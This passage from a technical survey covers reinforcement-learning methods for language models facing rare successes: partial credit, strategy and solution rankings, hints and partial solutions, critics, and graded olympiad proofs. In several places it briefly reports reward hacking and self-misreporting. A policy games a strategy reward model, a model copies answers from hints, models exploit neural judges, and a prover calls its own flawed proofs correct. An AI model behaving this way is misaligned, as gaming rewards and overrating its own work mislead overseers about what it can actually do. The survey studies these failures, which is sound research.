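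Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. They then trained it on 742 puzzles from the family, using 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model did not improve. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test.

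Sun and colleagues then started from a checkpoint of the partial-credit run and switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose suddenly, a pattern the researchers call *grokking*, and the final model solved nearly all of the 100 test puzzles.

A likely explanation is that partial credit made complete solutions rare instead of almost nonexistent. With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.01% produces a complete solution about once every 13 steps, while a rate of 0.1% produces at least one in about half of all steps. After the switch, only complete solutions earn a reward.

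Continuing with partial credit could hold the policy back because incomplete programs can together receive more positive advantage than a complete solution. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, one passes every test, eight pass 90% of them and seven pass 80%. With partial credit, the complete solution gets an advantage of +2.29, while the eight programs at 90% get +0.63 each, or +5.00 in total. With the all-or-nothing reward, the complete solution gets +3.87 and every other program gets −0.26.

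The puzzles in this family all require similar programs, so a model that discovers one method can solve nearly all of them. Solving a mixed collection of hard problems would require discovering many methods. As with the larger star graphs, the true pass rate before training may also have been slightly above the measured zero. It could have been up to about 0.02% if the researchers ran the model 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles.

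On ordinary programming problems, partial credit has made less difference. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two rewards on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Rewarding the share of tests passed led to faster learning early on and slightly higher pass@1 at the end, but lower pass@k for larger k. After training with GRPO, only 97 of the training tasks were solvable under one reward and not the other, and partial credit did not systematically make additional problems solvable. This fits Verma's experience with repairing real bugs, where partial rewards made the model more active but did not lead to more repairs.

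The two results are compatible. A model that already solves many of its training problems learns enough from complete solutions, so partial credit mostly saves time. But on the Manufactoria puzzles, the model had almost no complete solutions to learn from.

### Ordering goals by the length of their proofs

A finished proof in formal mathematics orders its goals, because each tactic brings the prover closer to the end. In 2022, Polu and colleagues used this ordering to train the estimates that guided their search. They sorted goals into eleven buckets by how many tactics each goal's proof needed, and trained the model to predict a goal's bucket. Bucket 10 held the goals with the shortest proofs, bucket 1 held those that needed more than 20 tactics, and bucket 0 held those that the search had reached but not proved.

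The buckets' finer ordering produced slightly but consistently better results than an older target that recorded only whether the search had proved the goal. With the buckets, the model proved 56.3% of held-out mathlib statements in one attempt and 66.3% in eight, compared with 55.6% and 65.9% with the older target. On miniF2F, the buckets were ahead by 0.2 points with one attempt and 0.8 with eight.

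Training on proof size could hardly have helped with statements the prover never proved, because Polu and colleagues discarded failed searches. Even in successful searches, every unproved goal went into bucket 0, whether it was false or one tactic away from a proof. They note that some of these goals were provable but the search hadn't pursued them.

### Ranking strategies

Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can't be ranked by the share of tests they pass, so they need another basis for comparison. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, compare the strategies behind the solutions. In their method, SURE, the policy writes a short strategy, naming theorems and intermediate goals, before it works out the details. They define a strategy's usefulness as the probability that a particular model, given that strategy, reaches the right answer. A good strategy followed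 by an arithmetic error can then rank above a bad strategy followed by a lucky guess.

The comparisons came from 32,000 problems. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B wrote eight strategies for each problem and tried to carry out each strategy 24 times, which makes 192 attempts per problem and about six million in total. Pairs of strategies were kept only if the results implied at least a 90% probability that one was more useful than the other. For example, a strategy with 12 successes ranks above one with seven, but 12 successes against eight doesn't meet the threshold.

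This left 53,464 pairs. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, judged whether each preference was mathematically reasonable, without access to the success rates, and 48,413 pairs passed. The same model also generated 17,197 new pairs, each with a sound strategy and a flawed one, bringing the total to 65,610.

The 90% filter produces a partial order that can't be reduced to ranked layers. A strategy with 12 successes ranks above one with seven, but a strategy with nine can't be ranked against either. Zhang and colleagues tested removing each source of pairs but not removing the filter, so their results don't show whether leaving out the uncertain pairs was better than ranking every strategy by its success rate.

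They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs with a modified Bradley–Terry loss. If r⁺ is the score of the better strategy and r⁻ that of the worse one, the loss is

log(1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻ − m)) + λ · [(r⁺)² + (r⁻)²]

The margin m is 0.5, so a pair with a gap of 0.5 incurs the same ranking loss as a tied pair would without a margin. The margin pushes the scores further apart. The second term, with λ = 0.02, keeps the scores close to zero. Without this term, adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged.

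During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward is 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.1 for the right format, and 0.2 times the strategy score scaled within the group. A wrong answer gets no strategy score. The table shows average accuracy in percent over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 47.0 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on strategies and solutions | 58.4 | 59.4 | 17.2 |
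| The same, then GRPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 19.2 |
| The same, then GRPO with strategy scores | 60.2 | 60.6 | 22.1 |

The strategy scores improved GRPO's results by 1.9 to 2.9 points on all three models. But for the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from the earlier fine-tuning on strategies the large model had extracted from reference solutions.

The reward model ranks strategies moderately well. Zhang and colleagues had the trained 4-billion-parameter policy write 20 strategies for each of 600 test problems and carry out each strategy once. The policy answered correctly with 80.9% of the fifth of strategies that the reward model scored highest and 77.1% of the fifth it scored lowest. In separate tests with three other models, the reward model ordered 65% to 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

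Scoring the strategies added only six GPU-hours to a 168-hour GRPO run. That figure excludes generating the comparisons, which took another 376 GPU-hours (47 hours on eight cheaper graphics cards). Others can reuse the comparisons, which would spread those 376 GPU-hours over more runs.

SURE provides almost no training signal on a problem the model never solves. If all 192 attempts fail, every strategy has the same success rate, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Even if a strategy succeeds in two of 24 attempts, the probability that it is better than one with no successes is only 88%, and it needs a third success to pass the 90% threshold. The pairs written by the large model could cover such problems, but wrong answers get no strategy score, so these comparisons don't affect the reward either when every answer in a group is wrong.

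Zhang and colleagues justify that rule with a run on Qwen3-4B that also gave strategy scores to wrong answers. Average accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 60.2% under the rule. Accuracy in that run peaked in the second of three passes through the data and then declined. They suspect that the policy had learned to write strategies that the reward model scored highly but that didn't lead to correct answers. The 0.9-point difference is small, and the run scored wrong answers in all groups, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from ranking wrong answers only in groups where every answer is wrong.

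### Ranking correct solutions

Orderings can also provide a signal when every answer is right. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base only on problems where all eight of its sampled solutions were correct, and tested whether it improved on harder problems.

One ranking method had a model compare every pair of solutions and ranked each solution by how many comparisons it won. The other ranked solutions by the policy's confidence, measured by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were on average. Training used either DPO on the best and worst solutions or a weighted version of RRHF. RRHF adds a penalty whenever a lower-ranked solution is more probable per token than a higher-ranked one, and also trains the model to imitate the top solution. The weighted version reduces the penalty for pairs of similar quality.

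The first task was adding and subtracting chains of numbers. The model initially got 10.6% of the harder sums right with one attempt and 51.5% with eight. After imitating its own correct solutions to easier, shorter sums, it scored 14.6% and 51.0%. Weighted RRHF with the confidence ranking raised these scores to 22.4% and 59.3%. Training on the ordering therefore improved accuracy on harder problems beyond what imitation alone achieved.

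On GSM8K, the result depended on who ranked the solutions. The untrained model scored 67.8%.

| Source of the ranking | DPO | Weighted RRHF |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (Qwen3-30B) | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Policy's confidence | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Random | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| Policy's own judgement | 69.3% | 55.4% |

The policy's own comparisons harmed weighted RRHF, even though every solution was correct. Its rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with the larger model's, while the confidence ranking had a correlation of 0.56. Confidence did not help when training started from an instruction-tuned version of the model. Self-judging may also get harder after preference training. In Nikazad and Ramanujan's experiment, the model recognised 67.8% of its own wrong answers before training on correct and incorrect solutions, and 44.7% afterwards.

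These rankings favour confident solutions, which reinforces methods the model can carry out reliably when the solutions are correct. They would be risky on problems the model never solves, because they would reinforce the mistakes it is most confident in. LENS deliberately favours the less confident wrong solutions instead.

### Lists compared with pairs

Training on only the best attempt and one other from a full ranking discards the order among the rest. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) measured whether models learn that order. One of their datasets has 5,383 lists of four responses to driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. They trained some models on whole lists with the Plackett–Luce loss and others on pairs that always included the best response.

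On new driving lists, the listwise models put 82% to 92% of the pairs of rejected responses in the right order. The pairwise models ordered 17% to 27% correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so they had learned roughly the reverse order. Models trained on all pairs, or on lists of three, ordered about 58% correctly. Listwise training had no such advantage on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses to general requests, where pairwise training slightly improved the order among the rejected responses.

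Neither dataset includes mathematical or programming solutions. The driving result shows that a model can learn to pick the best response while getting the order of the others wrong. When every solution in a group is wrong, that order is a large part of the available information. It is not yet known whether listwise training preserves the order of failed solutions.

Li and colleagues also found that a model can learn to rank responses well but still generate poor text. After listwise training on the driving data, Llama-2-7B picked the best response in 99.5% of new lists, but 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, mostly repetitions of the meaningless token "textt". Of 17 base models, 14 collapsed in this or a similar way, some only after longer training. The cause was a shift in the model's internal state that lowered the scores of good and bad responses by nearly the same amount,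 which barely changes a loss that depends on differences between scores.

The collapse depends on how large a gap the loss requires. The listwise runs scored responses by their average log-probability per token and kept widening the gap until it was very large. Standard DPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, so a small gap per token is enough. On UltraFeedback, at most 3% of the texts from the DPO models were degenerate, even after three times the usual training.

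## Hints and partial solutions as a starting point

Partial credit, rankings and penalties all work with attempts the policy has already made. A trainer who has a worked solution can also make success more common by letting the policy start partway through it. This leaves less of the problem to solve, so the ordinary 1-or-0 reward can work again. But the policy won't have this head start after training, so the method helps only if the skill carries over to solving problems from the beginning.

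### Starting near the end

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past ladders, a rope and a skull to reach a key before earning any points. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes a program trained with a recording of one successful game by a person. The program first played from a position near the end of the recording. Each time it could match the person's score from there, Salimans and Chen moved the starting position a little earlier, until the program could play from the beginning. It reached 74,500 points.

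Starting from a partial solution, like giving credit for correct openings, helps because the player has to find only one unfamiliar choice at a time. Suppose a reward requires ten correct choices in a row, and an untrained player gets each one right a tenth of the time. It succeeds once in ten billion attempts from the beginning, but once in ten if it starts just before the last choice.

The method requires a game that can restart from any saved position. This is easy to do with text, since the trainer only has to give the model the opening of a solution. Xi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, moving the starting point from the end of a worked solution towards its beginning. With Llama2-7B, they report an average gain of 4.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning on eight reasoning tasks.

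### POPE

Qu and colleagues applied the idea to problems that a model almost never solves, using a method called privileged on-policy exploration (POPE). *Privileged* means the model sees the extra information only during training, and *on-policy* means it learns only from text it has sampled itself. The model reads a problem and the opening of a reference solution, writes the rest, and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right. The update covers only the model's own tokens, so the reference text is never a training target.

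They collected 256 problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 of its rollouts. Each rollout could run to 32,000 tokens, so that problems would not look hard just because the answers were cut off. In the final evaluation, 0.57% of the model's attempts at these problems still succeeded, probably because the selection included some problems it can occasionally solve. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 128 times in a row about half the time.

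To choose a hint, Qu and colleagues cut the reference solution at several evenly spaced points and took the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeded at least once. If no opening worked, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. Each problem kept the same hint throughout training. Half of the training prompts were the same hard problems without a hint.

One of the problems places positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ in a circle, with n ≥ 4k, and asks for the smallest λ that the sum of the fractions

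aᵢ / √(aᵢ² + aᵢ₊₁² + … + aᵢ₊ₖ²)

can never exceed. The hint gives the sum a name, suggests the sequence 1, x, x², … for a small x, and stops. The model has to work out that n − k of the fractions then approach 1 and the other k approach 0, so λ is at least n − k. It also has to decide whether another choice of numbers could do better.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The AIME and HMMT (Harvard–MIT tournament) scores are for the 2025 competitions, with one attempt per problem and no hints.

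| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| The same with POPE | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
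| The same with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Ordinary training on the hard problems alone raised the success rate with one attempt from 0.6% to 13.6%, so most of the gain came without hints. With 16 attempts, hints added almost ten percentage points, or about 25 more of the 256 problems.

Hints made a much larger difference when the training data also contained easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems included, 2.2% of the model's attempts at the hard problems succeeded without hints and 14.0% with them. This may be the more useful result, because training sets usually mix difficulties. Adding hints also limits the damage that Qu and colleagues found when they used easier problems instead of hints.

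Adding an entropy bonus and allowing larger updates towards rare correct answers were meant to make the unaided model explore more. Both made its choice of tokens increasingly random, and neither made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable.

### Why practice with a hint can help without it

Suppose a solution needs an unusual opening, which the policy finds in 1% of rollouts, and a difficult completion, which it manages in 1% of the rollouts that get that far. Without a hint, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts contains a correct answer. A hint that supplies the opening raises the success rate to 1%, enough for training to begin. If training then raises that rate to 50%, the policy solves the problem 0.5% of the time without the hint. About one group in 25 now contains a correct answer, so ordinary training can reinforce the opening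 too.

This explanation assumes that the policy sometimes reaches the same point without help. The policy may never write the opening in the words of a human solution, but Qu and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because different texts can leave a model in similar internal states. A reasoning model also tends to restate a hint, check it, and go back to earlier steps, so its hinted rollouts cover many points near the start of the problem, including some it could reach without help.

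They tested this by changing the instructions. The usual version told the model to study the partial solution and complete it. The new version also told it not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any part of the hint. As the explanation predicts, training with the new version gave better results on the hinted problems and worse results on the unhinted ones, measured with 32 attempts.

In the problem about the circle of numbers, the model trained with the usual instructions later considered making each number much larger than those after it, without seeing the hint again. This is the idea behind the hint, although the model did not use the exact sequence 1, x, x², …. The model trained with the new instructions began by setting all the numbers equal. This is only one example, but it agrees with the overall scores.

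There is also a simpler explanation for the result. When the model restates the hint in its own words and then answers correctly, the reward reinforces the restatement along with the rest of its output. Training can therefore teach the hint's content even though it never uses the reference text as a target. Forbidding restatement also prevents this, so the experiment does not distinguish this explanation from the one based on similar internal states.

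### Hints that do too much

The experiment with the changed instructions also shows that a model can improve at using hints without improving as much at solving problems. *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with hints taken from solutions. The training reward rose quickly, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, stayed flat.

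In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) found that a model that always saw the complete solution during training learned to copy the answer in a few tokens. It earned high training rewards but did poorly on validation problems without hints, so training reward is a poor measure of progress when hints are present.

One remedy is to give hints that describe a strategy in general terms but leave out the solution. In Wang and colleagues' method, HINT, the model first tries the problem unaided and receives a hint only if every rollout fails. It then tries again with the hint. The update treats the new answers as replies to the original problem, so the model learns to give them without the hint.

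This creates a mismatch, because the model may have written tokens that would be very unlikely without the hint. Algorithms like GRPO limit how far one update can move a token's probability, and tokens beyond the limit contribute little. Wang and colleagues found that the share of the training signal within the limit fell to about 20% for methods that reveal parts of the solution but stayed much closer to GRPO's level with strategy hints. HINT also reduces the weight of hinted groups that cause large or uneven changes in probability.

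On Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO and BREAD both averaged 39.9% over four mathematics benchmarks. BREAD reveals enough of a solution for some but not all rollouts to succeed. Strategy hints raised the average to 42.1%, and the complete HINT method reached 42.9%. On the hardest level of MATH-500, HINT scored 66.4% and the other two methods each scored 58.2%, a difference of eleven problems. A 72-billion-parameter model had answered the training problems correctly, so these results concern problems beyond a small model's ability, not problems at the limit of what any model can do.

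Phan and colleagues' method, RGPO, adjusts how much of the reference solution it reveals. It divides each solution into equal parts and begins with no hint. If all unhinted attempts at a problem fail, RGPO reveals one more part on the next pass through the data, and if any attempt succeeds, it reveals one fewer. With four unhinted attempts per problem, hints therefore shrink on average once the pass rate exceeds about 16%, because all four attempts then fail less than half the time.

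The model then writes a new solution with the hint in view. If this solution earns a higher reward than every unhinted attempt, RGPO trains the model to produce it from the problem alone. Phan and colleagues tested how much this filter matters in a simulation where the reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult decision.

| Training in the simulation | Accuracy on new hard problems, without hints |
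|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning plus imitation of the flawed references | 12.8% |
| Complete reference always visible | 1% (chance) |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

RGPO without the filter did about as badly as imitation. With the filter, only 7.4 hinted solutions passed per run on average, but these were enough because the hard problems all drew on the same eight kinds of difficult decision. Real mathematics has far more kinds, so the simulation shows how learning can start from a few successes but doesn't establish how often that will happen.

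HINT and RGPO each beat GRPO on real problems in their own studies, but their scores aren't comparable, so it is unclear which of the two is better. Both studies report an average of 16.1% for the untrained Qwen2.5-3B on four mathematics benchmarks. After three passes through the training data, Phan and colleagues report 19.7% for GRPO, 21.8% for HINT and 26.8% for RGPO. After ten passes, Wang and colleagues report 29.0% for GRPO and 33.8% for HINT.

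### Imitating the solution instead

Qu and colleagues also tried training the model to reproduce complete reference solutions to the same hard problems. This reduced its AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%, and only 2.0% of its attempts at the hard problems succeeded, compared with 15.5% for POPE. Reference solutions are often short and polished, unlike the long working that the model has learned to write, and imitating them disrupted its way of reasoning.

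They also tried a closer match, in which the model imitated the opening of the reference solution followed by a correct completion of its own. After this training, the model scored 5.1% on the hard problems, and its choice of tokens was much less varied. The variety stayed low during later reinforcement learning, which left more of the hard problems unsolved than POPE did. Losing variety is especially harmful on hard problems because a correct solution is one of the less likely things a policy might write.

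Hints don't always have this effect. Wang and colleagues measured an average entropy per token of 0.143 for ordinary GRPO rollouts, 0.128 for rollouts with BREAD's partial solutions, and 0.188 for rollouts with strategy hints. Without hints, the models trained with BREAD and HINT had entropies of 0.183 and 0.198, both above GRPO's. High entropy doesn't guarantee useful variety, since nonsense can have high entropy too, but these models also solved at least as many problems on average as the one trained with GRPO.

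Imitation can work better when the target text resembles a model's own reasoning. To produce such text, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, had a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model write solutions and a *tutor*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare them with a reference. When a solution stalled, the tutor cut it back to the last useful paragraph, inserted a hint in the same style, and let the reasoning model continue. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then learned to imitate the finished texts.

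The hints had five levels. The lowest only named the next goal, and the highest carried out the step the reasoning model was stuck on. The level rose when the model made no progress and fell when it made progress. At first, the model often ignored hints, ending its reasoning immediately or returning to its old approach with a word such as "Wait" or "But". The researchers therefore blocked a list of such words, along with the token that ends the reasoning, for 200 tokens after each hint.

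The procedure produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, and 1,362 of these contained at least one hint. After removing defective texts, the researchers trained the small model on 2,009 of them. It scored 64.4% on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026, compared with 60.6% when trained on the reasoning model's unedited texts and 59.9% when trained only on the solutions that needed no hints. Including the solutions repaired with hints therefore seems to have helped, though the larger number of texts may account for part of the gain over training only on solutions without hints.

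*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for imitating an expert's solution one step at a time. It divides the solution into actions. The model sees the actions so far, reasons freely, and then writes the next action. The reward depends on how similar this action is to the expert's, and the reasoning doesn't have to match anything. The model can therefore receive a useful signal even if it would never reach the final answer. But a correct step from a different solution can earn a low reward, which makes the method stricter than POPE, where any completion with the right answer earns the reward.

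### Learning from a better-informed copy

RGPO belongs to a wider group of methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information. The informed copy might see the reference solution, a hint or the result of an earlier attempt. RGPO uses whole solutions written by the copy, but a trainer can also use it to score individual tokens. The ordinary model writes a solution, and each token y gets the advantage

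A(y) = log π_informed(y) − log π(y)

where π is the model's own probability for the token and π_informed is the copy's.

Suppose the model gives a 5% probability to the token that begins the right substitution, and the copy, which is given the solution, gives it 60%. If the model writes this token, its advantage is +2.48. A token with 70% from the model and 20% from the copy gets −1.25. An all-wrong group can therefore produce a detailed signal without a larger teacher. However, the copy may favour a step because it was given the answer, even if a model without the answer would have no basis for taking that step. RGPO checks final answers, which removes wrong solutions but not those that reach the right answer by luck.

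Phan and colleagues work out when hints are worth using. Let p be the chance that an attempt without a hint succeeds, and s the chance that an attempt with a hint succeeds after all the unhinted attempts have failed. For the same total number of attempts, giving hints on some of them makes at least one success more likely exactly when s is greater than p. In a simplified model with only two possible responses, they also prove that the expected training time for ordinary GRPO grows at least in proportion to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the initial pass rate. With hints, it grows no faster than log(1/p₀), provided that the chance of success with strong hints never falls below a fixed minimum.

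### Eleven methods on the same problems

Most of these studies use different models and data, which makes their methods hard to compare. Fu (2026), in *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, used eleven methods to train Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, on the same visual mathematics problems. Each method ran for 500 steps, with 256 problems per step and four rollouts per problem.

A strict answer format nearly distorted Fu's selection of problems. Fu first had the model attempt 52,964 problems eight times each. The automatic check required answers in a fixed format and accepted only 3.5% of the attempts, but 43.4% were correct when Fu scored the same outputs by their meaning. Choosing "hard" problems by the strict score would mostly have selected problems where the model failed to follow the format.

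Fu instead scored answers by meaning and kept the 21,630 problems that the model solved at most once in eight tries, using 20,830 for training and 800 for testing. At the start of training, every answer was marked wrong in 85% to 97% of GRPO's groups. The strict check was also the training reward, so some of those answers may have been correct but in the wrong format. Before training, giving the model half of a reference solution as a hint raised its accuracy from 7.2% to 34.4%.

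In the table, distillation means learning from the token probabilities of a larger model with 7 billion parameters, not from those of an informed copy. DynaMath is a separate set of computer-generated visual problems. Another language model judged all the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Held-out hard problems (%) | DynaMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hints plus imitation of the hint, weight 0.002 | 52.4 | 32.9 |
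| Value network trained by classification | 53.6 | 31.9 |
| Hints | 51.4 | 31.2 |
| Hints plus fading distillation | 49.4 | 30.8 |
| Hints plus imitation of the hint, weight 0.001 | 52.0 | 30.8 |
| GRPO plus fading distillation | 49.6 | 30.6 |
| GRPO plus distillation on failures only | 40.8 | 29.1 |
| Distillation only | 40.5 | 29.1 |
| Distillation with openings from the teacher | 38.8 | 28.1 |
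| GRPO | 41.0 | 27.5 |
| Value network trained by regression | 39.2 | 27.0 |
| Untrained model | about 0 | 25.8 |

The first six methods did clearly better on the held-out problems than the other five, but Fu warns against ranking the methods within either group because each had only one training run. In an earlier round, repeated runs of GRPO had varied with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The 8.4-point gap between the groups on the held-out problems is much larger than that. On DynaMath the gap is only 1.5 points, so it could partly be luck.

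Even plain GRPO rose from near 0% to 41.0%. If between 3% and 15% of the groups were mixed, each step had roughly 8 to 38 groups to learn from, which was evidently enough. Hints added another ten or eleven points. They had given no advantage over GRPO in an earlier round with easier problems, where the share of all-wrong groups started at 77% and fell to about 30%. Hints are thus most valuable when successes are very rare.

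The three versions that used hints, either alone or with an added imitation term, scored almost the same on the held-out problems. The benefit therefore came from starting partway through the solution, and imitating the hint added little or nothing. Fu included a hint in 95% of the rollouts at first, reduced this share to 5% over the first 300 steps, and trained without hints for the remaining 200.

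The two value networks differed only in how they learned to predict success. The first predicted a single number and was trained to minimize squared error. The second was trained as a classifier that assigned probabilities to 101 narrow ranges of values. Using the classifier raised accuracy on the held-out problems from 39.2% to 53.6%. DeepSeek-AI and Kazemnejad and colleagues had both found value networks unreliable for text, and Fu's result suggests that the training method may have been part of the problem.

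Fu attributes the poor results of pure distillation to the teacher, which solved only 27.9% of the problems in the pool, and argues that a student cannot exceed what its teacher knows. But the student scored 40.5% on held-out problems from the same pool. Either the teacher and student were scored differently, or the limit is not as strict as Fu claims. Distillation worked better when it supplemented the reward and was gradually phased out. Combining it with hints gave no further improvement, presumably because both help the model find its first successes.

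The choice of test set could have reversed these conclusions. In earlier rounds, Fu had measured general ability on 319 other problems, 69% of which were four-option multiple-choice questions. All methods scored close to chance on these questions. Across the eleven methods, the ranking on this older set correlated at −0.74 with the ranking on DynaMath, while the ranking on the 800 hard problems correlated at +0.89. Fu suggests that the older set rewarded models for continuing to guess a letter, as the untrained model did.

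### Problems without a reference solution

Almost all of these methods require training problems that somebody has already solved. A stronger model can sometimes write the reference solution instead of a person, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in an example from Qu and colleagues. If neither people nor existing models can solve a problem, there is no solution to take a hint from, and training can help only through skills learned on other problems. POPE's improvement on HMMT, from 31.0% to 37.8%, is some evidence that skills can transfer in this way, though HMMT problems are of a familiar kind and have known answers.

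A reference solution may also be unreliable. Qu and colleagues reproduce a human solution whose writer claims that smaller sets of numbers "will fail" but never proves it. A hint from such a solution can still lead to the right answer, and POPE rewards the model only if it reaches that answer. A model trained to imitate the solution would also copy the gap in the argument.

Written feedback on the model's own attempts doesn't require a reference solution. Singh and colleagues have one model attempt a problem, a second model (the *critic*) comment on the attempt, and the first model try again. They train the critic according to whether the second attempt succeeds, so it learns to write comments that help this particular model, since even a correct comment is useless if the model doesn't know how to act on it.

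With models of about one billion parameters, accuracy on MATH-500 was 36.6% after GRPO, 39.6% with a fixed comment telling the model to think carefully, and 46.6% with the trained critic. The comparison favours feedback because GRPO's score is for a single attempt and the other two are for a second. With the trained critic, the second attempt was 11.4 points better than the first, so the first scored 35.2%, slightly below GRPO. The critic clearly helped while it was present, but there is no sign in these results that the model became better at solving problems without it.

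A single model playing both roles reached 46.8%, so the method does not need a stronger critic. It still needs some second attempts to succeed, because if they all fail, the critic's comments all earn the same reward of 0 and neither model has anything to learn from. On AIME 2024, one round of comments raised Qwen3-1.7B from two correct answers out of 30 to four.

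## Olympiad proofs graded by another model

Nearly all training so far on mathematics outside proof assistants rewards a correct final answer, but a correct answer can follow from an invalid argument. Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concerns n lines that together cover a triangle of grid points with n points along each side. It asks how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not horizontal, vertical or parallel to the line x + y = 0. The answer is 0, 1 or 3 for every n ≥ 3. Someone can guess this by working out the case n = 3 by hand, and an answer checker would reward the guess as much as a proof. Other olympiad problems ask only for a proof and have no final answer to check. *Proof-RM* (2026) gives this gap as its reason for building a reward model that judges proofs.

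Rewarding only complete proofs makes successes rare again. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, began with a model that scored 69% on AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers. The model scored 6% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, where the whole argument is graded. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so rigour may not explain the whole gap.

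### A grader that has to justify its criticisms

DeepSeek-AI had avoided neural judges when it trained DeepSeek-R1, because models learned to exploit them. Ten months later, the same company trained a model to grade proofs and used the grades as rewards. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, use three grades:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
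- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

DeepSeekMath-V2 collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. The grading model reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a grade. If its grade is s′ and the mathematician's is s, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, so a grade of 0.5 for a proof the mathematician graded 0 earns half the maximum.

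Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if it invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, a model that checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with invented reasons earns little or nothing. The average quality of the grader's criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. Because the same meta-verifier was used in training, part of the rise may only show that the grader learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier scores highly.

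The model that writes the proofs (the *prover*) has a different weakness. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader easily found errors. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the grader's grade, s′ is the prover's own grade, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the prover's written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets 0. The table gives the highest reward possible in each case.

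| Grader's grade | Prover's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that admits its proof failed gets some reward, but always less than one that overrates a partly correct proof. Shao and colleagues expect the prover to get the most reward by finding and fixing as many faults as it can before it finishes.

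The reward formula also produces a signal when every proof in a group gets a grade of 0. Suppose four of eight responses admit that their proof fails and four claim success. Their rewards are 0.24 and 0, which the standard GRPO formula turns into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as in a group with four correct proofs. The update teaches the model to recognise its failures, which is more useful than learning to use the right tags but still doesn't show it how to prove the statement. The grade of 0.5 helps more directly with that. If two proofs in a group get 0.5 and six get 0, the first two each get an advantage of +1.73, although neither is complete.

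The grader and prover then improve in turn. The prover starts from the grader's weights and trains against its grades. As the prover improves, its errors get subtler, and its new proofs become training material for the next grader. To label them, the current grader writes several independent analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier judges each reported fault several times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a grade of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no rate of agreement.

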